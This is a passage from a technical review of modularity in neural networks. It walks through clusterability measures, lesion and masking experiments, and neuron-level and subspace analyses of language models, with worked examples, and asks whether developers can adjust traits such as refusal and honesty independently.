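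Repeating the selection does not break the association as sexual reproduction would. If the developer trains several new versions of the winner and chooses again, each version starts with the same pair of modules, and differences between the versions can only add to what the winner already had. Later training may happen to raise honesty in a version with few refusals, but no step reshuffles the old modules. Combining weights from two models could do so. In the four-checkpoint example, the refusal module of the fourth checkpoint and the honesty module of the first would, if they worked together, give 4% refusals and 90% honest answers, a combination that none of the checkpoints has. Transplanting modules in this way is feasible only if they are separate, so modularity still matters to a developer who combines models as well as choosing among them.

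Copying models whole could also affect whether modular designs become common. Wagner and Altenberg describe how a gene variant that makes useful mutations more frequent can spread by hitchhiking with them. This works only without recombination, which soon separates the variant from the mutations it helped produce. Models copied whole meet that condition, so an architecture that made it easier to improve one trait without harming others could spread together with the improvements. This argument extrapolates from genes to machines, and developers also choose architectures for cost and speed, which may or may not favor modular ones.

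## Clusters in the weights and activations of trained networks

Most networks have no built-in division between behaviors, so any modules they contain must have formed during training. One way to look for modules is to examine the weights without running the network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues did this by dividing a network's neurons into clusters to measure its structural modularity. Filan and colleagues introduced the method in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which they later replaced with the 2021 paper and a companion paper on what the clusters do.

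### The normalized cut

The method treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight between neurons in adjacent layers is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. For a division of the neurons into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $i$. The volume $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the edge weights of every neuron in the cluster, so it counts an internal edge twice, once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

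In an invented network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the weights from input 1 to hidden neuron 1 and from input 2 to hidden neuron 2 are 3, and the other two weights are 1. The weights of each neuron's edges add up to 4. If input 1 and hidden neuron 1 form one cluster and the other two neurons form another, each cluster has a volume of 8, and the edges between the clusters have a total weight of 2. The n-cut is $2/8+2/8=0.5$, and a quarter of the total edge weight crosses the boundary.

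Any network with uneven weights will divide into clusters to some extent by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer at random, find clusters again and compare the n-cuts. The small network's weights can be arranged in six ways. In two of them, the two large weights share no neuron, and the n-cut is again 0.5. In the other four, both large weights attach to the same neuron, and the lowest n-cut is $4/10+4/6\approx1.07$. The original network is more clusterable than the average shuffle, but a third of the shuffles have the same n-cut, so it would fail the test of having a lower n-cut than every shuffle. Such ties are much rarer in a network with thousands of weights.

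The four less clusterable arrangements also show why the formula divides by volume. Separating the most weakly connected neuron from the rest would cut a total edge weight of only 2, compared with 4 for the more even division. But separating that neuron gives an n-cut of $2/2+2/14\approx1.14$, which is higher than the more even division's 1.07. Without the volumes, the best "cluster" would often be a single neuron with weak connections.

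Checking every possible division is infeasible in a large network, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm finds the eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues. In the example, with the neurons ordered input 1, input 2, hidden 1, hidden 2, the first two are $(1,1,1,1)$ with eigenvalue 0 and $(1,-1,1,-1)$ with eigenvalue 0.5. The second is 1 on one cluster and $-1$ on the other, so it separates them. For $k$ clusters, the algorithm uses each neuron's entries in the first $k$ eigenvectors as its coordinates and groups neurons that lie close together.

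The graph leaves out some information that matters for correlated responses. It discards the signs of the weights, so it can't distinguish cross-connections that cancel from ones that add up. It also assigns whole neurons to clusters, so it would miss functions that occupy separate subspaces of the same neurons.

### Image networks compared with their shuffles

In the 2020 paper, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles converted to grayscale (CIFAR-10). After training, they pruned 90% of the weights, because pressure to have few connections may cause modularity in biological systems. They also trained versions with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They divided each network into four clusters and compared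 it with 320 shuffles. The percentages below are the n-cut divided by four.

| Dataset | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Weight crossing clusters, trained | Weight crossing clusters, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 43.2% | 50.3% |
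| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 46.0% | 49.9% |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions. These networks had learned the task poorly, with a test accuracy of about 42%.

The trained networks differ reliably from their shuffles, but not by much. Even in the most clusterable group, 43% of the edge weight crosses between clusters, compared with about 58 to 61% in untrained networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The results also depend on the number of clusters. With seven or ten clusters, all the MNIST networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles, but with two clusters none were.

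Clusters seem to form because the network learns something, not simply because training changes the weights. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than untrained networks, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the researchers reduced the set to 3,000 noise images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

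Filan and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of input lead to separate regions. They trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and images of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If the networks had devoted one region to each kind of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone. With 12 clusters, pruning and no dropout, the n-cut was 7.96, between the values for lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88). The researchers caution that the line images are artificial, but the result does not support the idea that a network trained on several domains divides itself by domain.

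A task that combines two separate computations had some effect on clustering. Filan and colleagues trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, so that a network could recognize each digit separately before combining them. After pruning, all five networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions, compared with three of five when the two digits were always the same.

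The evidence is mixed for larger networks. Filan and colleagues trained versions of VGG, a convolutional network for image recognition, on CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, each node of the graph is a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. With pruning and dropout, all five networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 6.34 against 7.98. With pruning but no dropout, none were, and the shuffles were far more clusterable than the trained networks (3.60 against 8.13).

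They also examined six networks trained by others on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the differences in n-cut were only about 1% to 7%. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, and its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. This difference is far too large to be chance, but it only lowers the share of edge weight that crosses between clusters from 34.9% to 34.4%. The most clusterable network, Inception-V3, had an n-cut of 2.91, and its shuffles averaged 2.94. Its clusterability therefore comes almost entirely from its design, in which parallel branches process the same input, rather than from how its learned weights are arranged.

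### Training that rewards clusters

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of making networks more clusterable. One adds a penalty to the training loss on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues from the spectral method. In the small example, the second eigenvalue is 0.5 and would fall to 0 if the crosswise weights disappeared, so a penalty on it weakens connections between clusters. They tested the penalty on small networks that classified shrunken MNIST digits. After pruning, it reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles rose from four to seven out of ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffles of the penalized networks averaged even lower, at 8.14, so the penalty made the weights more uneven without arranging them into unusually good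 clusters.

The other way is to start training from clustered weights. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. They trained the networks as usual. On MNIST with pruning, the average n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 with standard initialization, and test accuracy was almost unchanged (98.3% against 98.4%). The method had little effect on convolutional networks, though the researchers used a weaker version there.

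These experiments show that a network can become considerably more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, at least on easy tasks. But the tags were random and unrelated to the digits. A low n-cut in these networks may mostly reflect the initial weights, and it doesn't show that the clusters have different functions.

### What the clusters do

Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters matter in one network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They removed one cluster's neurons from one layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Some of the clusters' sets of neurons met all their criteria: they contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons, and removing them reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups did. But many sets were too small, or removing them reduced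 accuracy too little. Filan and colleagues write that their 2020 paper provides "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

Hod, Filan and colleagues extended this to a range of image networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They built some graphs from weights and others from correlations between activations. They then compared each cluster's neurons in a layer with 19 random groups of the same size, measuring importance and coherence. A group is important if switching it off reduces the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond consistently to the same feature of the input. Both are indirect measures of specialization, because if each group carries out one necessary subtask that no other group performs, removing it should reduce performance and its neurons should respond to similar features.

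Hod and colleagues used two statistics. For the first, they ranked each cluster against its random groups, so that a low percentile $p_i$ means an unusually important or coherent cluster, and computed

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, clusters based on activations had coherence values above 2, compared with about 0.98 by chance in this setup. Values above 2 correspond to a geometric mean percentile below 14%, compared with about 38% by chance.

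The second statistic measures effect size. If removing a cluster reduces performance by $x$ and removing a random group reduces it by $\mu$ on average, the statistic is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all clusters. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that $x$ is about 10% larger than $\mu$. The two statistics can disagree. Suppose that removing a random group always lowers accuracy by two points, while removing a cluster lowers it by six points for three of ten clusters and by one point for the other seven. The value of $2x/(x+\mu)$ is 1.5 for the first three and 0.67 for the others, so the average is 0.92. The typical cluster then matters less than a random group, even though more clusters are highly important than chance would produce.

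Hod and colleagues found much the same pattern. Compared with random groups of neurons, clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, but not always more important on average. They were also reliably more coherent, but only with respect to features other than the class label, so the neurons in a cluster tended to respond to similar visual features but not to the same kind of object.

Neither test shows functional modularity in the sense of a damage matrix with large entries only on the diagonal. Hod and colleagues measured how much a lesion reduced overall performance, so a cluster would count as important whether every class depended on it or only one did.

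### Two modules with an adjustable connection

It is also possible to build in the structure and see whether separate functions follow. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network receives one handwritten digit. The whole network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. The sub-networks can solve this by each recognizing its own digit and telling the other only whether it is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the sub-networks from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000. They measured structural modularity as

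$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the sub-networks are separate.

They measured how far each sub-network specialized in its own digit in three ways:

- They passed its output through a bottleneck of five neurons, retrained only the connections after the bottleneck, and tested how well it could recognize each digit.
- They searched for the 5% of the whole network's weights that best recognized a digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network.
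- They measured how similar its activations were across pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

Each measure gives a value $M_{\text{own}}$ for the sub-network's own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ for the other digit, and the specialization score is $(M_{\text{own}}-M_{\text{other}})/(M_{\text{own}}+M_{\text{other}})$. If a sub-network recognized its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 10% of the time, the score would be 0.8.

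All three scores rose with structural modularity, but they were all high only near its maximum. The bottleneck and activation scores began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks were present. The score based on the location of weights rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4, where 11% of those possible connections were present. At $Q=0.35$ there was little or no specialization, although 85% of all connections were inside the sub-networks.

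This makes the clusters in ordinary networks look like weak evidence of separate functions. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned MNIST networks into two clusters, about 17% of the edge weight crossed between them, no less than in their shuffled networks. The comparison is rough, because Béna and Goodman counted connections while Filan and colleagues summed their weights, and the architectures differ. Béna and Goodman's network was also small, and its task needed very little communication. But if a moderate number of connections is enough to mix two functions that could easily have stayed separate, a developer can learn little from a modest reduction in the n-cut about whether two traits will change independently.

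### Communities and modules in language models

These early results all come from small networks or image classifiers. Two later studies looked for groups in language models and defined the groups by how the model processes particular texts, rather than by which neurons connect to each other.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tuned relative, each with about 7 billion weights. By "module" they mean a single weight matrix, such as one of the four in an attention layer, so their modules are much larger than neurons. They used ChatGPT to label which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning, working memory or empathy, each question in 174 multiple-choice sets required. For each set, they pruned the weights that mattered least for answering its questions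 and recorded how much of each matrix remained. This linked skills to matrices. They then strongly linked matrices that mattered for the same skills and used a standard algorithm to group the matrices into communities.

Each community of matrices had its own mixture of skills, but these mixtures did not match the categories that psychologists use. Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the skills by the matrices they shared and compared those groups with four categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. A model's internal groupings might still be real and useful without matching human categories, so Bhandari and colleagues tested them by intervening.

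Bhandari and colleagues chose training questions that suited the skills of a community and fine-tuned only that community's matrices. They compared this with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen matrices and with fine-tuning all of them. Training the matching community changed the weights more than training random matrices but was no more accurate, and training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. This is a causal test of where a model can learn a skill, and the result is evidence against strong localization. It doesn't show which matrices a model depends on for a skill it already has, because they did not remove communities and measure the effect. The random matrices were also similar to the ones they replaced, since each was of the same type and only one or two layers away. If a skill is spread across neighboring layers, both versions of the training would have changed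 matrices involved in it.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped individual feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They recorded how active each neuron was on each text, relative to its own average, using equal numbers of texts from seven categories: coding, math, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. An algorithm then divided both the neurons and the texts into $K$ matched groups without using the category labels. It alternated between moving neurons and moving texts to increase the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own group, multiplied by a score that is higher when the groups are closer in size.

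In the 7-billion-weight model with ten groups, the average activation of neurons on their matching texts was 0.70 standard deviations above their usual level. If the activations were independent random noise, assigning each neuron to whichever of ten fixed groups of 700 texts it favored would give only about 0.06, so the neurons do tend to be active together on related texts. A simple classifier could also identify a text's subject category from its ten average activations alone. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing and 73% for the best of the other clustering methods. With 15 groups, it was right 82% of the time.

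But the experiment can't establish that these modules are "decoupled", because Yu and colleagues required every neuron to belong to exactly one group, intended to represent its main function. If a neuron is 0.9 standard deviations above its average on programming texts and 0.8 above on math texts, the algorithm puts it in the programming group or the math group, and the partition doesn't show its role in the other function. Yu and colleagues note that earlier researchers, who identified the neurons for each function without this rule, found considerable overlap. The grouping also depends on the chosen number of groups, $K$. A single programming group at $K=10$ split into several more specialized ones at $K=20$.

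Yu and colleagues measured co-activation without switching off any neurons, so their groups show selectivity but not which neurons the model needs for a task. They also sorted texts by subject, so their results don't show whether the same neurons produce refusals in every subject. Answering either question requires lesions, which researchers have also carried out in language models.

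## Lesion experiments: does removing one part spare the other functions?

Researchers have lesioned networks by removing single weights, neurons, and directions in the activations, and they disagree about how cleanly functions separate.

### Masks that isolate the weights for one task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a test that works on individual weights. They freeze a trained network and give each weight a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. They then train only these probabilities on examples of one subtask, with a penalty that lowers the probabilities of weights that aren't needed for the subtask. Finally, they delete the weights whose probability is below one half. The resulting binary mask can only keep or delete weights. If it could also rescale them, it might change what the network computes.

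The weights that a subtask's mask keeps are enough for that subtask, but the network may also use them for other things. Csordás and colleagues therefore invert the mask, deleting the weights it had kept, and test the network again. If that subtask fails and the others still work, the deleted weights served only that subtask.

Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need the same function twice. To study specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input signalled which one to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped mainly in the input and output layers and less in the layers between, so the networks had specialized to some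 degree. The researchers thought the separation might still be too weak to stop training on one operation from interfering with the other.

To study reuse, researchers trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. These are the accuracies of a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps) after lesions with inverted masks.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
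|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation even though both sums require the same operation, because the network had learned addition twice. A double dissociation therefore doesn't show that two tasks involve different kinds of computation. Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether tasks share weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. In their explanation, a network can reuse an adder only if it can send different numbers to it, and ordinary weights can't easily move data without also transforming it.

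Researchers trained a network on all kinds of commands, such as "jump twice", to translate them into sequences of actions. They then learned a mask, which switches off some of the network's weights, from a subset of commands that illustrated every rule but lacked some combinations of words. The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations, which means that the full network had relied on weights specific to them. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a mask learned without airplanes greatly reduced accuracy on airplanes and barely affected the other classes. The masked network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

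A language model could in principle learn refusal in the same piecemeal way, with separate weights for each kind of conversation. Training it to refuse less in one kind would then leave the others unchanged. But these networks were small, and large models may not duplicate functions to the same extent.

### Languages and academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, removed neurons from three dense language models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. The models' feed-forward layers contain 939,008 neurons in total. The researchers divided text into domains in two ways, by academic subject (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code).

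For each neuron $n$ and domain $d$, they measured the average size of the activation, $M_{d,n}$, and computed the domain's share of the total:

$$\sigma_{d,n}=\frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',n}}.$$

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its largest share was above 0.60, meaning it was more than 4.5 times as active in that domain as it was on average in the other three.

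No neuron in any model met this standard for academic subjects. In each model, 99% of neurons had a largest share of at most 0.39, so they were no more than about twice as active on one subject as on the others. For languages and code, 1.14% of neurons were selective in Qwen, 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral.

The researchers then set the activations of the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a domain to zero. They left out the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall, because removing those harms every function. For languages and code, they measured damage as the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, minus the same average after removing an equal number of neurons at random. The unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

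Removing a domain's neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. The loss on the other three domains changed by 0.06 nats or less on average. In the most extreme case, removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 5,000. The same lesion raised the loss on English text by 0.013 nats.

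This is close to the ideal damage matrix, with large entries only on the diagonal. But the damage may come largely from the final steps of producing text, because the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, which finalize the prediction of the next token. A model that can no longer write Chinese might still understand it, and testing next-token prediction on Chinese text doesn't show whether the model has lost its understanding or only its ability to write.

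Armstrong and colleagues also report that the sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlap, with any two sets having at most 0.29% of their combined neurons in common. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection method pushes the overlap below the roughly 1% expected for two random sets that each contain 2% of the neurons. A neuron's shares add up to one, so a neuron with a high share for Chinese cannot also have a high share for Spanish. Most pairs of subject sets have less than 0.2% in common, even though the subjects lack selective neurons.

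Removing the neurons for one subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. For languages and code, the ratio ranged from 37 to 595. Armstrong and colleagues call the subject matrices flat, although a ratio of 2.4 indicates a weak preference. Removing the neurons for elementary science harmed performance on all four subjects, probably because its questions rely on general vocabulary and common sense.

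Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English consist mostly of different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons and leaves the neurons for English mostly unchanged. Questions about cells and questions about differential equations both use English grammar and similar academic vocabulary, so training on them adjusts mostly the same neurons. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on text with more or less overlap.

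They did test whether the lesions affected a function outside the four domains, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems written in English. The table gives the percentage of 150 problems that each model solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen (1.5 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
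| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, a far larger drop than from any other lesion in Qwen and Mistral, even though the problems contain no code. This may be because code is full of digits and operators, so neurons that handle those would look code-selective.

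With 150 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about four points. An error of this size can make Qwen appear to improve after a random lesion, but it is too small to explain the effect of the code neurons. Llama also lost 13 points without its English neurons and 10 without its Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama's Chinese training text contained more mathematics than Mistral's, but this is a presumption. Llama's lesions were less selective than they appear in the damage matrix for its four domains.

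### Grammar, arithmetic, physics and other minds

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about what other people think. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models divide the same way. They ran six dense models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

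Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". A method called attribution patching then gives each neuron $i$ the score

$$s_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The score estimates how much this preference would fall if the neuron's activation were replaced with its value on the alternative prompt. If a neuron's activation is 4 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and its gradient is 0.5, its score is 1.5. If its activation were 4 on both prompts, its score would be zero even if the model depended on it heavily.

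For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without being given their domains, came close to recovering those domains (adjusted Rand index 0.78). Bhandari and colleagues, who grouped whole weight matrices, had found almost no match with psychologists' categories.

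Large language models used the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words, and to a lesser degree for arithmetic and computer code. They therefore reuse some neurons across different inputs, unlike the small networks that learned addition twice.

If two sets of equal size have 12.9% of their combined neurons in common, each shares about 23% of its neurons with the other; at 3.0%, each shares about 6%. Two tasks in the same domain therefore rely mostly on different top-scoring neurons, so a domain is more like a loose family of circuits than a single module. Tasks from different domains still share about 60 times as many neurons as two random sets of this size, which would share only about 0.1%.

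The lesion experiment tested whether disrupting the neurons selected for one task impaired performance on another. For example, while the model worked on an arithmetic problem, the researchers replaced the activations of neurons selected for a logic task with the values those neurons have on an alternative arithmetic problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

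| Domain | Its neurons disrupted, loss on its own tasks | Its neurons disrupted, loss on other domains | Other domains' neurons disrupted, loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language separates most cleanly from the other functions, and social reasoning, whose differences were not statistically significant, separates least. The social reasoning tasks include judging whether an action is moral or appropriate, which is closer to a model's behavioral traits than grammar or arithmetic is, though judging an action is not the same as behaving well.

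Tasks in the same domain have similar wording, so Han and colleagues also tested whether wording could explain the grouping. They grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, and the best of four similarity measures gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score from grouping them by neurons. They then repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The division therefore seems to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

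The method makes separation easier to find because it excludes much of what the tasks have in common before comparing them. Both prompts in a pair require the model to read English, follow the instructions and produce an answer in the right format. Neurons that do this in the same way for both prompts score about zero, and replacing their activations changes nothing.

The size of the damage also depends on the kind of lesion. In Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, the researchers tested both replacing activations and setting them to zero. Losses within formal reasoning were 32.9 points with replacement and 6.2 with zeroing, and losses within language were 19.6 and 8.5. Replacement does more harm because it gives the model information that points to the wrong answer, while zeroing only removes information, which the model often managed without. Zeroing still mainly affected the targeted domain,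 with losses of less than one point in other domains, but the neurons are less indispensable than the main results suggest.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons for academic subjects, while Han and colleagues found fairly distinct ones for cognitive domains. These results conflict partly because "domain" can mean either a subject or a kind of operation. Biomedical and history questions cover different subjects, but both require a model to read English and recall facts. Subject-verb agreement and multiplication require different operations. A network could have separate neurons for different operations but none for academic subjects.

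The researchers also selected neurons differently. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2.0 on math questions and 1.8 on biology questions, so it is hardly selective by mean activation. If its exact value determines whether the model answers 101 or 102 on math questions, but later layers ignore it on biology questions, attribution would assign it to math. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier work in which one method identified neurons as language-specific from their activations, but removing them had almost no language-specific effect. They screened by activation themselves and acknowledge that this may miss neurons that matter.

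Removing more neurons also makes the damage less specific. In Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, Han and colleagues found that removing the top 0.05% of neurons caused 12.9 times as much loss within domains as in other domains. This ratio fell to 4.7 for the top 1% and 2.6 for the top 5%. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%, which is in the range where even the cognitive domains separate much less sharply. Their ratio of up to 2.4 for subjects is close to the 2.6 at 5%, although the two studies measured damage differently.

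Model size may contribute too, because the models in the study of cognitive domains have between 3 and 80 times as many weights. Armstrong and colleagues found that language lesions did more damage in larger models, but their three models come from different developers and differ in more than size. Size had no clear effect among the six larger models, where the ratio of losses within domains to losses across domains was 6.1 for the smallest, 12.3 for one with 32 billion weights and 8.5 for the largest. Neither group applied the other's method to its own models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

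For a developer, the choice of which neurons to remove matters more than which study is right, because both found sets whose removal has concentrated effects and both found less specific effects for other sets or other divisions of the task. These models are all dense, so the results don't settle whether experts in a mixture-of-experts model would divide functions more cleanly.

### Directions instead of neurons

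The comparison so far treats a module as a set of neurons. Saha and colleagues also test for separate subspaces, which they find either by rotating the activations (the orthogonal level) or by applying a map that can also stretch and skew them within limits (the linear level).

The linear level covers cases that rotation can't. Suppose neuron 1 carries $a+b$ and neuron 2 carries $b$, with $a=3$ and $b=1$, so the activations are 4 and 1. Later layers read $b$ from neuron 2 and get $a$ by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. Switching off neuron 2 sets $b$ to 0 but also changes $a$ from 3 to 4. No rotation lets each quantity be removed without changing the other, because $a$ and $b$ shift the activations along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are not at right angles. A linear map can convert the activations to $(a,b)=(3,1)$. Setting the second number to zero and converting back gives activations of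 $(3,0)$, so $b$ is 0 and $a$ is still 3.

To score a pair of lesions, Saha and colleagues define a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\min(S_1,S_2)-\max(C_1,C_2).$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the drops in accuracy on the function that each lesion targets, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the drops on the other function. The index is the smaller of $S_1$ and $S_2$ minus the larger of $C_1$ and $C_2$, with negative values set to zero. A single lesion with bad side effects can therefore bring the index to zero.

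One study applied an index of modularity to recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned eleven tasks from cognitive psychology. Two of the tasks share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a signal, and in the other it reports which of two signals is stronger. For this pair, networks with the softplus activation function, which gives only positive values, had an index of 0.59 at the neuron level, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a linear map. Networks with tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1, had 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47. Measurements at the neuron level alone would therefore suggest that the tanh networks have no modules for these tasks.

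A researcher with a flexible enough map might find modules in anything, so Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs of tasks that do share computation, such as judging which of two signals is stronger with and without a delay between them. The linear map gave an index of at most 0.05, even in the most favorable setting.

The researchers also trained networks to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Neither neurons nor rotations separated the two functions, but a learned linear map did, with an average index of 0.26. The index was below 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activations just as much and 0.01 for a map learned from shuffled answers, so the learned map finds a separation that was already there.

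The average accuracies after lesions show that the separation is incomplete.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| The remaining directions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduces decisions about motion to guessing but lowers performance on color by only 3.6 points. Removing the directions that belong to neither the motion nor the color subspace lowers performance on both functions by about 15 points. The network has separate parts for motion and color and a shared part that both use, so a change to the shared part could affect both functions.

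Saha and colleagues also report separable subspaces in pretrained models for the content and style of images and for the grammar and meaning of sentences. To test these, they looked up the nearest neighbors of each image or sentence within each subspace, rather than removing a subspace and checking whether the model could still do one task. In GPT-2 XL, neighbors in the grammar subspace tended to have the same sentence structure, and neighbors in the meaning subspace tended to be paraphrases. Rotations and linear maps produced this separation in that model, but selecting single neurons did not.

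This shows that the two kinds of information occupy different directions in the representation, but not that the model could lose one and go on using the other. Saha and colleagues name behavioral tests as the natural next step. For the academic subjects, their work means that there may be selective directions even if there are no selective neurons.

### Decodable information is not always detachable

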